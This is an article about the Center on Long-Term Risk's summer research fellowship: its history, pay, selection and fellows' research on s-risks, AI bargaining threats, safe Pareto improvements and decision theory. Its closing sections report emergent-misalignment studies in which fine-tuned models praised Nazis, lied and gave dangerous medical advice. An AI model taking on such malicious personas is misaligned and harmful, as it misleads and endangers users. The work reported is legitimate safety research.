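# The Center on Long-Term Risk Summer Research Fellowship

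## What the fellowship is and how it has changed since 2020

The Summer Research Fellowship is a paid programme that the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a charity in London, has run every summer from 2020 to 2026, usually between June and September. For about two months, each fellow works on a research project under a mentor, who is usually a CLR researcher. The projects aim to prevent suffering on an astronomical scale, above all suffering that advanced AI might cause. CLR says on its *Summer Research Fellowship* page that the main purpose is to help fellows with their own careers by letting them learn about the field, find out whether research suits them and improve their skills, and that research results are welcome but secondary.

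### S-risks and conflict between AI systems

CLR's central concept is the *s-risk*, a risk of suffering in cosmically significant amounts, relative to expected future suffering. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2022* (2022), CLR described the outcomes it fears most as ones in which a significant fraction of all future sentient beings cannot escape intense misery. Human extinction alone would not qualify, since a world without sentient beings contains no suffering.

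To illustrate what CLR has in mind, suppose two AI systems with different goals each control enormous resources and are bargaining over how to divide the rest. The first cares about the welfare of sentient beings. The second knows this and threatens to create billions of artificial minds and torment them unless the first gives way. The first refuses, either because it thinks the threat is a bluff or because it has bound itself never to yield to threats. If the threat was sincere, the second system torments those minds, although neither system wanted this for its own sake.

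An s-risk needs a cause that is both very powerful and very lasting. In 2022, CLR thought that transformative AI, meaning AI able to change society profoundly, was the most likely way for suffering on this scale to become permanent. The charity similarly writes on its *About us* page that as AI systems shape the world more deeply, the harm they can do grows beyond anything seen before.

The focus on conflict goes back to a research agenda that CLR published in 2019. Its preface, quoted in *Our plans for 2020* (2019), lists three routes to an s-risk: malevolence, accident and conflict. CLR judged conflict to be among the most important, tractable and neglected of these. It was especially concerned about threats against altruistic values, and gave the Cold War as an example of how dangerous strategic threats can be. A threat is most effective when it targets what the other side most wants to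 avoid, so someone bargaining with an altruist has a reason to threaten suffering, whereas accidents are not aimed at the worst outcome. According to *Plans for 2021 & Review of 2020*, malevolence then became CLR's second focus area, including the question of how an AI system might come to want suffering, which was central to the fellowship five years later.

CLR also holds, as an ethical premise, that large amounts of happiness cannot easily outweigh suffering, especially extreme suffering. People who reject this premise can still care about s-risks. CLR has told donors that they might do so because they doubt the future will be good enough to make preventing extinction the first priority, or because they think too few people work on s-risks.

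### From Switzerland to London

CLR began in July 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, the name given in the EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk* entry. Volunteers did all the work, and according to CLR's *Transparency* page the institute spent nothing in its first year and $28,422 in its second. Two Swiss organisations, GBS Switzerland and Effective Altruism Switzerland, carried out its activities in 2015. They were the predecessors of the Effective Altruism Foundation, the Swiss charity that housed the institute until its operations moved to an independent UK charity at the end of 2021.

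The organisation had offices in Basel and then Berlin before it moved to London in late 2019, hoping to attract and keep staff more easily and to work with researchers in London and Oxford. It announced its new name on 6 March 2020 (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2020). At the end of 2019 CLR was only considering a summer programme, so the move came before the first fellowship, which had nine fellows. According to CLR's review of 2020, COVID-19 ended its plans for research workshops that year. The review gives no location for the fellows, who may have worked in the new London office, remotely or both.

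### A fellow's summer

The routine has stayed much the same. According to the 2022 call for applications, *Apply to CLR as a researcher or summer research fellow!*, fellows agree on a project with a supervisor, who meets them every week and comments on their work. Some supervisors are experts from outside CLR. Fellows also attend team meetings and occasionally present their progress.

For many fellows, the summer is more about learning than finishing papers. CLR reports that some began what became their main project more than a month into the fellowship, which leaves less than four weeks in an eight-week programme. This is a good reason not to judge a round by what its fellows have published by September.

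CLR says that past fellows often belonged to one of four groups:

- people very early in their careers, such as undergraduates or even high-school students, who have a strong interest in s-risks and want to try out research;
- people seriously considering a change of career to s-risk research, who want to test their fit or to work at CLR;
- people already committed to reducing s-risks who plan a career elsewhere and first want a grounding in macrostrategy, the study of which broad actions now would most improve the long-term future;
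- people with research experience, for instance from a PhD, whose interests overlap with CLR's, whether or not they put s-risks first.

CLR no longer treats these groups equally. In its calls for 2025 and 2026, it wrote that it was mainly looking for people from the second group and that the bar for everyone else would probably be higher. The general description still puts the fellows' careers first, but CLR has clearly also used the recent rounds to find staff.

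### Length, pay and place

The fellowship has become shorter and, since 2023, better paid. The first two rounds lasted three months. According to *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*, CLR ran two cohorts between the end of June and the end of October 2021. The fellowship lasted nine weeks in 2022 and has lasted eight weeks every year since.

| Year | Length | Monthly pay offered | Place | Main selection task |
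|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 months | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| 2021 | 3 months | not stated | not stated | not stated |
| 2022 | 9 weeks | £4,000 in London | London preferred | proposal, up to 12 hours, £400 |
| 2023 | 8 weeks | £1,800 to £4,000 | London preferred | proposal, up to 12 hours, £250 |
| 2024 | 8 weeks | £4,000 if in London | London or Berkeley, undecided at the call | proposal, up to 12 hours, £350 |
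| 2025 | 8 weeks | £4,925 | London or Berkeley | research test, about 8 hours, £350 |
| 2026 | 8 weeks | £4,925 | London preferred | research test, about 8 hours, £350 |

The odd range for 2023 came from a funding shortfall. CLR had cut its planned budget for that year by 30 per cent, and staff had taken voluntary pay cuts to stretch its reserves to six months. When CLR opened applications in *Summer Research Fellowship 2023* (2023), it could not yet say what it would pay, but it hoped to pay the top of the range. The number of places also depended on funding. The later rate of £4,925 is 23 per cent higher than the old one. An older version of CLR's general page, *Summer Research Fellowship*, still gave £4,000 while applications for 2025 were open.

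COVID-19 also affected the 2022 call, in which CLR promised to arrange remote work if the offices could not open. The location was uncertain again in 2024, this time because CLR was considering moving some staff to the San Francisco Bay Area, where more AI research goes on, as Clifton (2023), then its executive director, wrote in the annual review. In its February 2024 call, CLR therefore asked applicants whether they could work from London, the Bay Area or both, and planned to choose by mid-April. *Summer Research Fellowship 2025* (2025), the next call, gives application figures for the 2024 round but not its location, so it is unclear which CLR chose. By then CLR had offices in both London and Berkeley and wanted fellows to sit near their mentors, though Berkeley was in practice open only to people who already had the right to work in the United States. For *Summer Research Fellowship 2026*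 (2026), CLR named only London, with remote work possible for those who could not easily travel.

The numbering of the rounds is also inconsistent. Clifton called the 2023 round the fourth, which fits a start in 2020. CLR later called the 2025 round the fifth in its *2025 Plans* and again in its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025). But CLR lists a round for every year from 2020 to 2026, which makes 2025 the sixth and 2026 the seventh. A miscount seems the simplest explanation, since CLR lists a 2024 round and reports offers for it.

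### From a proposal to a test

From 2022 to 2024, applicants first submitted a form and a CV, which CLR expected to take two to three hours for someone who already knew its work. Those who passed wrote a research proposal of up to two pages, along with shorter sketches or a list of further ideas. This second stage took up to twelve hours, and an interview followed. In 2023 and 2024, selection depended heavily on whether a mentor wanted to supervise the applicant, and CLR published each mentor's interests so that applicants could tailor their proposals to them.

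The application process for 2025 and 2026 has four stages. The first is a form that takes as little as five minutes. The second is a set of written questions that takes one to three hours, and the third is a paid research test of about eight hours. The last is a video interview, in which candidates for experimental work present their test results.

Asking for a proposal favours applicants who already have ideas. To write a good one about, say, bargaining between AI systems, an applicant has to know what others have tried and which questions are open, and most people who know that are already close to CLR. The test puts more weight on carrying out research and explaining it. CLR said it had shortened the first stage for the sake of people interested in empirical AI safety research who knew less about its work on s-risks. Applicants rejected at the first stage used to spend an evening on it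 and now spend a few minutes, while the total time needed to reach the interview fell from as many as fifteen hours to around ten. The newer procedure is probably worse at measuring whether someone can find a good question without help.

The fellows' work has also changed. Until 2024, CLR told applicants that they would work "autonomously", but the word doesn't appear in the two later calls. In 2026, candidates for the experimental stream could propose their own topic, choose one from CLR's list, or join a staff member's existing project.

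CLR asked for more research experience in 2026 than in 2025. In 2025 it wanted programming experience for experimental work and considered experience with language model research helpful but optional. In 2026 it was primarily looking for people who had done research before, preferably with language models. It also dropped the remark, included in the calls from 2022 to 2025, that many past fellows had little or no research experience.

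### The mentors of 2023 and 2024

CLR's two lists of mentors show what fellows could work on before experiments became the main focus. The 2023 list had six mentors. Anthony DiGiovanni offered projects in open-source game theory, which studies games between programs that can read each other's code, to model how AI systems might fail to cooperate. DiGiovanni also wanted to know how alignment techniques could keep early general AI from locking in a catastrophic bargaining error, and where a preference for conflict might come from. Jesse Clifton listed the same interests, plus malevolent actors and, last, tests of language models for traits relevant to s-risks.

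Emery Cooper and Daniel Kokotajlo both proposed work on evidential cooperation in large worlds, the idea that acting well by the values of agents elsewhere in the universe makes it more likely that they act well by ours, even without any contact. Cooper also proposed work on decision theory in bargaining. Kokotajlo, who had left CLR for OpenAI in 2022 and so mentored from outside, added commitment races, in which each side hurries to bind itself before the other can, which may end in disaster. Abram Demski offered the theory of rational deliberation and the foundations of agency, and Caspar Oesterheld pointed applicants to a website and blog.

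The 2024 list had eight names. DiGiovanni and Nicolas Macé planned to co-mentor work on open-source game theory, commitment races and safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), which are changes in how agents bargain that leave no party worse off. Mia Taylor wanted fellows to build tests for beliefs, preferences and abilities that make a language model more likely to enter a conflict, and to find which training methods strengthen or suppress them. Clifton had moved to the same topics. Julian Stastny offered to mentor work on designing tests for s-risk-relevant properties and on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a property to see whether a test detects it.

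Tristan Cook's field was quantitative macrostrategy. One suggested project was to study how proposals to pause AI development would change the chance that several powerful AI systems emerge side by side. Others concerned evidential cooperation and ways of combining language models that might make commitment races less dangerous. David Althaus proposed research on malevolent people and ideological fanaticism. Oesterheld was again open to any project within his broad academic interests.

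The fellowship's move towards experiments was well under way before CLR announced it. In 2023, one mentor in six mentioned tests of language models, and in 2024, three in eight mainly offered work on testing AI models.

### The turn to language models

CLR's reasons for the change were partly strategic. In its plans for 2025, it argued that many promising technical measures against s-risks have to go through AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. It wanted a reputation with those groups for one line of research that outsiders could readily judge, which game theory kept in internal documents could not provide. Clifton had conceded in 2023 that much of the year's work was not public. In the same review, he wrote that it was unclear how much today's language models can teach about the later systems CLR wants to influence, but he thought the practice was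 worth having anyway. That is a sensible answer for an organisation building up skills and contacts, but it doesn't resolve the doubt about the findings themselves.

For 2025 CLR offered three experimental subjects: personas, the consistent characters that language models display, and how training produces malevolent ones; how models behave in long interactions with one another, especially hostile ones; and how AI assistants might help with strategy research. A few fellows could still work on macrostrategy. CLR warned that it had mentors for only two to four fellows and might take none. Four came, and Taylor (2025) reported in *Summer Update 2025* that Anders Cairns-Woodruff, Arun Jose and Daniel Tan were studying personas. The fourth, Matt Hampton, worked on "strategic readiness", CLR's name for research on when a measure against s-risks helps and when it backfires.

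The leadership changed twice during that year. Clifton stepped down as executive director in January, and Cook became managing director with Taylor as interim research director. Taylor stayed until the fellowship ended, then left at the end of August for Forethought, another research organisation, after concluding that other work on the long-term future would do more good. Taylor said this was largely because of not sharing CLR's special concern for suffering. Cook then led CLR alone, with Niels Warncke in charge of experimental research. The change of subject was partly Clifton's doing, since Clifton had already planned in 2023 to write an experimental agenda and hire people for it. Under Cook, Taylor and Warncke the research narrowed, and by the end of 2025 personas were the only experimental theme and SPIs the main conceptual one.

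Accordingly, most places in 2026 were for research on personas, particularly the conditions under which a model becomes spiteful, sadistic or punitive. Applicants could also work on SPIs, either testing how models reason about them or working out when an AI system would have an incentive to use them. CLR expected to take at most one person for macrostrategy, to study how measures against s-risks might fail or do harm.

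Eight fellows started in June, according to CLR's *Summer Update 2026* (2026). Six of them work on personas: Fadi Benzaima, Maxime Cugnon de Sévricourt, June Hunter, Jord Nguyen, Benjamin Sturgeon and Alejandro Wainstock. Cadence James works on macrostrategy. Ching Lam Choi works on SPIs with a mentor from outside CLR, Nathaniel Sauerberg, and is the only fellow working on conflict between AI systems, once the charity's main concern. CLR still counts SPIs among the most robust defences against catastrophic AI conflict and says that very limited capacity is holding the work back, so the small share of fellows reflects a shortage of people more than a loss of interest.

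To find more people for it, CLR set up a separate four-week online course on SPIs for August 2026, at five to seven hours a week, and said the course would also test participants' fit for jobs it planned to offer. In the same update, CLR said its persona research would now focus on malevolent personas and that a new agenda would follow. Applications for the 2027 fellowship are not yet open, but CLR has a mailing list for people who want to know when they open.

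## Theoretical and modelling work by fellows

### Threats, commitment races and surrogate goals

Adding numbers to the threat described earlier makes the bargaining projects that mentors have offered easier to follow. System B makes the threat, and system A is its target. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, and each system's payoff measures how good an outcome is by that system's own values.

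| Outcome | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| B makes no threat | 0 | 0 |
| B threatens and A gives in | −10 | 10 |
| B threatens, A refuses, B torments the minds | −100 | −5 |

B loses 5 by carrying out the threat, so once A has refused, B would rather not do it. The threat is therefore believable only if B binds itself in advance. If B does so first and A knows this, A does best to give in and lose 10 rather than 100. But if A has already bound itself to refuse, and B knows that, B would gain nothing from a threat and would lose 5. Each side therefore wants to commit first, which sets off a commitment race. If both commit before learning what the other has done, they end up in the bottom row, the worst outcome for both.

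Clifton wrote in the 2023 review that many researchers thought commitment races might be an important cause of AI conflict, but that nobody had explained precisely how they would cause it. Clifton reported significant progress on this question, including on when safe Pareto improvements could prevent catastrophic conflict.

Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer developed the idea of a safe Pareto improvement (SPI) outside the fellowship. One way to make such an improvement is to give A, the target of a threat, a surrogate goal. Suppose A starts to treat the manufacture of a billion steel cubes of a certain size as exactly as bad as the torment of a billion minds, but otherwise responds to threats as before. B can then threaten to make the cubes, which harm nobody, instead of threatening to torment minds.

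Suppose A refuses one threat in five. If B threatens the minds, it can expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5 = 7, so it makes the threat, and A can expect −0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −28. If B threatens to make cubes instead, and would lose the same 5 by carrying out the threat, it still expects 7. A, judged by its original values, now loses only the resources it sometimes hands over, so it expects −8, which is 20 better than before. The improvement is called "safe" because neither side does worse than before whether A gives in or refuses, so nobody needs to know how often A refuses.

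However, B must believe that A will give in to the new threat as often as to the old one. If B suspects that A would refuse half of all cube threats, it expects only 2.5 from making one and goes back to threatening the minds. A must believe that the surrogate goal won't attract extra threats. Suppose B would have threatened the minds only one time in five, perhaps because it feared retaliation from others, but threatens to make cubes every time. A's expected loss then rises from 5.6 to 8, and the change is no longer an SPI. In 2021, Vojta Kovařík published formal objections to surrogate goals, mostly written during a trial at CLR, according to its *Plans for 2022 & Review of 2021*.

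Nathaniel Sauerberg, a fellow in 2022, later worked with CLR and Oesterheld on B's side of the problem. According to Clifton, they looked for ways to make a surrogate goal credible, such as monitoring computing power. This could presumably help B check which system A is really running.

They also wanted the goal to be "counterfactual", meaning something that AI systems would not adopt anyway. Whether SPIs meet this condition is the main doubt about the approach. If advanced AI systems are good enough at bargaining to adopt SPIs unprompted, research on them today adds little. But the systems might also refuse. In the example, A gets the entire gain of 20, so B could demand a share before agreeing, which would start a new dispute. CLR still treated this as an open question in its 2026 call. The case for working on SPIs now depends on some systems using them only with help, and it is unclear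 how wide that range of systems is.

### Cook on grabby aliens

None of the seven published projects that CLR lists as having begun in the fellowship is directly about commitment races or SPIs. The most elaborate is *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, which Tristan Cook, a 2021 fellow, published in 2022 with Daniel Kokotajlo as supervisor. CLR wanted to know whether civilisations from Earth will ever meet alien ones, because its worries about conflict could extend to them.

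The model builds on work that Robin Hanson and colleagues published in 2021. If intelligent life depends on *n* "hard steps", each very unlikely within the time available, the chance of completing them all grows with the *n*th power of that time. With three hard steps, a planet that stays habitable for 50 billion years has a thousand times the chance of one that lasts 5 billion. Some stars will burn for trillions of years, so humanity seems to have arrived very early. To explain this, Hanson and colleagues proposed that *grabby* civilisations will soon fill the universe, after which no new ones can appear. A grabby civilisation expands at a large fraction of the speed of light and visibly changes the space it takes over.

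Cook's version has eight uncertain quantities, including the number and difficulty of the hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable, the share of civilisations that become grabby and how fast they expand. Cook set three prior distributions over these quantities, called bullish, balanced and bearish according to how common they make life. For each possible universe, the model calculates the number of civilisations like ours, meaning those that arise 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, on a planet that has been habitable for about 4.5 billion years, and see no grabby neighbours.

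The next step depends on how one reasons from one's own existence. The *self-indication assumption* (SIA) tells us to reason as if we were drawn at random from all possible observers. The *self-sampling assumption* (SSA) has us drawn from the observers who actually exist in some reference class. If *N* is the number of observers like us in a universe and *M* the number in the reference class, then:

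- under SIA, posterior probability ∝ prior × *N*
- under SSA, posterior probability ∝ prior × *N* / *M*

The self-indication assumption (SIA) favours universes with many civilisations, but not so many that grabby ones would have crowded us out or become visible, while the self-sampling assumption (SSA) favours universes in which we are typical.

Cook preferred a third approach, which is to decide what to bet on instead of what to believe. It weights each universe by its prior probability, the number of copies of the decision-maker in it, and how much their decisions matter there. The answer then depends on whether one cares about total or average welfare.

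| Credence, or betting weight, on humanity being alone in the observable universe | Bullish | Balanced | Bearish |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| SSA, reference class of civilisations that are not grabby | 64% | 85% | 92% |
| Bets of a total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Bets of an average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |

The choice of approach matters much more than the prior. With the balanced prior, the same evidence supports either near-certainty that aliens exist or 85 per cent confidence that they don't, depending on the approach. Cook leaned towards total utilitarianism, which means acting as if aliens exist. But in a toy model of conflict, Cook found that if civilisations would fight over everything within reach, a total utilitarian may do better to act as if we are alone, since there is less to gain in a universe with rivals.

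Robin Hanson (2022), in *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, objected to the SSA results. Cook had claimed that many hard steps and very long-lived habitable planets are incompatible with what we observe. Hanson answered that this is true only without a deadline, and that Cook's priors made a deadline unlikely from the start. Those priors had medians of 0, 1 and 3 hard steps and a median of about 10 billion years for the longest habitable time, whereas the median planet lasts 5,000 billion years. Hanson argued that with a deadline, only a modest preference for short-lived planets remains.

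Cook conceded in reply that the prior on hard steps had been naive, but calculated how likely our situation is under each pair of values, which doesn't depend on the prior. In one case with seven hard steps, raising the longest habitable time from 10 to 1,000 billion years made our situation about 10,000 times less likely, even with a deadline. This is because long-lived planets can still have more time than Earth before the deadline. If it falls 20 billion years after the Big Bang, some planets will have had 15 billion years for the seven steps against Earth's 5, which makes them roughly 2,000 times more likely to produce a civilisation. I think this is a good answer on compatibility, but the 85 per cent does depend on the prior, and falls to around 58 with one that favours long-lived planets.

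### Kollin on decision theory

Whether two AI systems cooperate may depend on how each reasons about the other's choice. Sylvester Kollin wrote two posts on this during the 2022 fellowship. Both concern the twin prisoner's dilemma, in which an agent and a twin who reasons the same way separately choose whether to cooperate. In the version on the LessWrong page *Psychological Twin Prisoner's Dilemma*, each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

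Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the action that causes the best results. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent's choice cannot affect its twin's, and defecting earns an extra $1,000 whatever the twin does, so CDT recommends defecting. Evidential decision theory (EDT) also counts what an action indicates, and cooperating is evidence that the twin will cooperate. Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, tells an agent to choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. Exact copies that follow FDT therefore cooperate.

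Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, argued that this result does not hold outside the thought experiment. Real agents have limited computing power and can only approximate an ideal theory, and two agents will do so in different ways. Because they then run different algorithms, the output of one does not determine the output of the other, although the two are correlated. The usual form of FDT counts only what one's algorithm determines, so it recommends defecting, as CDT does. A version based on conditional probability also counts the correlation and recommends cooperating if the agents are similar enough.

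With the payoffs above, "similar enough" is a low bar. On the evidential version, cooperating has the higher expected payoff once the chance that both agents choose alike exceeds 50.05 per cent. On the usual version, cooperating matches defecting if there is just a one-in-a-thousand chance that both agents run exactly the same algorithm. Kollin considered this possibility but thought the chance too small, because there may be infinitely many ways to approximate a theory. Such a small chance is plausible for two systems built separately, but much less so for two copies of one commercial model.

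The only comment under the post argues that the "logical" links in such models are practical tools that different agents may draw differently, so nothing forces an FDT agent to treat a near-copy as unconnected. Kollin did not reply there, and had admitted in the post to not having a firm grasp of what causation between logical facts means. The objection seems right to me, but defenders of FDT still have to say how similar a near-copy must be to count as connected.

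Kollin's second post, *FDT is not directly comparable to CDT and EDT*, rejects Yudkowsky and Soares's main argument for FDT, that it "outperforms" its rivals. As the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz explains, they measured rationality by how well an agent fares. Kollin invented a theory called GDT, which defines an agent as its genes. Identical twins then count as one agent and cooperate, so GDT beats CDT in a prisoner's dilemma between them. Kollin called such a victory meaningless because it comes entirely from the definition of an agent, which turns the dilemma into a different problem. In Kollin's view, FDT wins in the same way, by defining an agent as an algorithm.

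A commenter pointed out that someone who follows GDT will cooperate with a twin who has the same genes but another decision theory, and will lose everything when that twin defects. They asked whether theories like FDT have a similar weakness. Exact copies of an algorithm do make the same choice in the same situation, so the analogy with genes is weaker than Kollin's argument requires, though the first post shows that exact copies are rare.

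*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL* reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each preferred functional decision theory in 100 of 100 trials, while Kimi K2.6 moved towards causal decision theory after training on games like the twin dilemma. These stated preferences don't establish how the models would act in a real conflict.

### Crawford on whether the future will be good

Neil Crawford, a fellow in 2024 with Cook as mentor, took on a question that comes before much of CLR's work. If we should expect a good future, preventing extinction looks more urgent; otherwise preventing astronomical suffering does. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, examined an optimistic essay that the AI researcher Paul Christiano wrote in 2013, and rebuilt its argument from three premises:

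1. People who care most about the long-term future will have disproportionate influence over it.
2. Their values are only modestly worse than Christiano's own, by Christiano's lights.
3. If both of these are true, the future will be good.

To test the second premise, Crawford used the replicator equation from evolutionary game theory, dx/dt = x(f − f̄). Here x is a group's share of the population, f is the rate at which its values spread and f̄ is the average rate. With only two groups, the faster one eventually takes over. If people with good long-term values start at 1 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.5 a year against 1 for everyone else, they reach about 60 per cent in ten years. (For a rate of 1.1, Crawford has them reaching 5 per cent within 7 years. The equation gives about 17, which doesn't affect the argument.)

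Crawford then added fanatics, who also care intensely about the future. They start at 0.2 per cent and spread at a rate of 1.8. The first group now peaks at just over 20 per cent and then declines, while the fanatics keep growing. Crawford granted that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead permanently, but saw no reason to think the well-meaning group would either. Fanaticism has spread fastest in times of fear and crisis, and fanatics may seize power without many followers.

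Crawford disputed the first premise, arguing that people who take the long view are more cautious about drastic, irreversible steps than people with purely short-term aims, who may reshape institutions with little thought. The third premise can fail because even well-meaning people may lose control of their AI systems or give them values they would later regret. Crawford concluded that we have no principled way to assign a precise probability to the future being good.

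In a footnote, Crawford raises the objection that, by the same reasoning, fanatics can fail to make the future bad, just as good people can fail to make it good. Crawford replies that the future can go badly in many more ways than it can go well. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because most futures that fall short of good may simply be empty or dull, and those are not s-risks.

Christiano also wrote in his essay that he suspected altruists would create most of the value in the world even with 1 per cent of its resources, in which case they don't need to win Crawford's race. That helps only if the other 99 per cent isn't used to produce suffering on a similar scale, and fanatics might use it that way. Crawford therefore has a good case against confidence in a good future, but the model can't be used to estimate how likely a terrible one is, because its growth rates are assumptions.

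Writing for Forethought in 2025, William MacAskill put the chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but expected the future, given survival, to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible ones. These estimates support improving the future over merely securing it, without implying that it will contain more suffering than happiness.

### Shorter projects and unpublished research

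Jack Koch, a 2021 fellow, wrote two posts about agency and the mind. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* discusses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we treat something as an agent when attributing beliefs and desires to it helps us predict its behaviour. The idea is useful for AI because it lets us ask whether a system behaves like an agent without first working out what goes on inside it. In *Integrating Three Models of (Human) Cognition*, Koch tries to combine three accounts of human thinking.

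Jia Yuan Loke's *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk* is the only historical project on the list. It covers cases in which the people developing a technology tried to limit its dangers themselves, which is relevant to CLR's hope of influencing AI companies. CLR says on its fellowship page that Loke started the project as a fellow, but lists it as a staff publication in its 2021 review. Loke may have joined the staff by the time it came out.

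The list on the fellowship page is short for a programme that has run seven times, and it is incomplete. For example, it leaves out Kollin's posts, which CLR reported in 2022 as work done in the context of the fellowship. The list is also misleading about what CLR worked on, because most of CLR's research on commitment races and SPIs has stayed internal.

Caution is probably part of the reason that much of CLR's research has gone unshared. CLR asks applicants to be careful with *information hazards* (true information that could do harm if it spread), and it has said that it takes care in how it talks about s-risks. A detailed account of which threats work best against altruists would be an obvious thing to keep private. But the reasons CLR has given for the backlog are more ordinary. In 2022 it said that much of its unshared research was still in progress, and that Kokotajlo and Emery Cooper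 had many ideas they had not written up. A year later, Clifton described the backlog as "research debt" and made turning it into shareable work the priority for the first half of 2024.

The public projects are only a partial sample of what fellows did, and probably over-represent subjects that were safe to discuss and easy to finish alone. Specialists took some of this work seriously. According to CLR, S. Jay Olson, who studies extraterrestrial civilisations, called Cook's report "fascinating and complete". There is much less evidence about the quality of the other work. In its review of 2021, CLR admitted that it did not evaluate its research systematically, especially through outside experts, and blamed a lack of capacity and its own unusual priorities.

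## Experiments by fellows

### Agents with different ideas of fairness

The earliest experiment on CLR's list of fellows' projects is about AI systems that are willing to cooperate but still fail to do so. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) considered companies that independently train AI systems and then have them negotiate with each other. Every company may want a fair deal, but there are several reasonable ideas of what is fair.

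The problem appears in a small game in which two players each choose Bach or Stravinsky and get nothing unless they make the same choice. The first number in each cell is the first player's payoff.

| | Second player: Bach | Second player: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First player: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Players who want the largest total payoff should both choose Bach, which yields 5 rather than 4. Players who want to raise the lowest payoff should both choose Stravinsky, where it is 2 instead of 1. Players who want to maximise the product of their expected payoffs should toss a coin to decide between the two outcomes (3 × 1.5 = 4.5, against 4 for either outcome alone). If the first player aims for the largest total and the second aims to raise the lowest payoff, they choose differently and both get nothing.

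The researchers trained agents on a repeated version of this game and on a grid game in which two players collect coins. Some coins can only be collected by both players together, and these give one player a larger reward. A player can collect the other coins alone. The total reward is largest when the players always collect the joint coins, but the split is more equal when the player who gains less from them collects some of the other coins. For comparison, the researchers used two games with only one obvious way to cooperate, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a simpler coin game. One type of agent took into account how its opponent would learn from its behaviour. The other played a form of tit-for-tat, cooperating by a fixed standard and punishing departures from it.

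Agents from separate training runs cooperated well in the two comparison games. In the bargaining games, they did slightly worse when they shared a standard of fairness and much worse when they didn't. The results were clearest in the harder coin game, scored on a scale where 0 is a breakdown and 1 is the best possible result by one of the standards. Two tit-for-tat agents scored 0.82 when both maximised the total payoff and 0.95 when both also penalised inequality. The score fell to 0.12 when the first player maximised the total and the second penalised inequality. It was 0.92 with the standards swapped, probably because each agent then followed the standard that favoured the other. If so, the danger comes from standards that favour the agent following them, which are the ones a company is most likely to pick.

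The proposed remedy is an agent with several standards. When its opponent does something unexpected, the agent checks whether another standard on its list would explain the move. If so, it picks a standard again at random. If not, it punishes the opponent. In the failing pair, giving both standards to the second player raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69, and giving them to the first raised it to 0.91.

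An agent that accepts either standard is at a disadvantage, because it ends up following its opponent's whenever the opponent won't switch. Every company would therefore like its own system to insist on one standard and other companies' systems to accept either, which is much the same problem as a commitment race.

These agents were small networks that knew each other's payoffs exactly and could not communicate. Stastny and colleagues suggested training agents that could discuss which principle to use, and today's language models can do this. Such discussion should clear up honest misunderstandings, but it would not remove the advantage of being stubborn, which, according to the paper's argument, remains even when agents can exchange reliable messages.

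### Personas and emergent misalignment

After CLR turned to experiments on language models in 2025, its fellows studied systems that might do damage deliberately, whereas Stastny's agents had done damage that neither side intended.

A language model learns from text by many people and can write in many voices. Its developer then trains it to answer as one character, a helpful assistant. Researchers who study personas investigate what makes the model answer as a different character. In its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025*, CLR called malicious personas an especially worrying failure from the standpoint of s-risks. The bargaining example suggests why, since an indifferent AI system torments minds only if a threat fails, while a sadistic one could torment them without having made a threat.

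In 2025, Jan Betley, Daniel Tan, Niels Warncke and colleagues reported that such a character can appear by accident. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on coding tasks whose answers contained security holes that the user had not asked for and the model did not mention. They then asked it questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time, and 65 per cent when the prompts evoked a coding task, according to a later summary by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that follows training on a narrow set of examples.

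Two control datasets help to explain it. Models trained on secure code stayed well behaved. Models trained on the same insecure code, but with users requesting it for a legitimate purpose such as teaching, also stayed well behaved on the ordinary questions, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself.

CLR describes this paper as a collaboration and does not list it as a fellowship project, although Warncke is a former fellow and Tan became a fellow that summer.

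*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* reports that experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict the result. It also reports that a model can learn to misbehave only in the narrow task, but that general misbehaviour is a more stable and efficient solution for training to find. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed Owain Evans, another author of the original paper, says that when OpenAI repeated the experiment, the model wrote in its reasoning that it needed to adopt a "bad boy persona".

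### Woodruff's dataset of unpopular tastes

Anders Cairns-Woodruff, a 2025 fellow who publishes as Anders Woodruff, asked whether data with nothing harmful in it could also make models misaligned. Models that had become misaligned after training on medical disinformation, lies or *reward hacking* (scoring well by exploiting flaws in a task) shared a liking for art and music that most people dislike. In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) trained models on these tastes alone.

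The training data consist of questions about taste and the assistant's short answers, which express a love of things like out-of-tune recorder solos or Soviet-era housing blocks. Woodruff picked some unpopular preferences, asked the model Claude Sonnet 4 for more, and used a model to write the conversations from prompts that never mentioned harm. After fine-tuning on these conversations, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to 15.9 per cent of the questions from the original study. The effect also appeared in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from another company.

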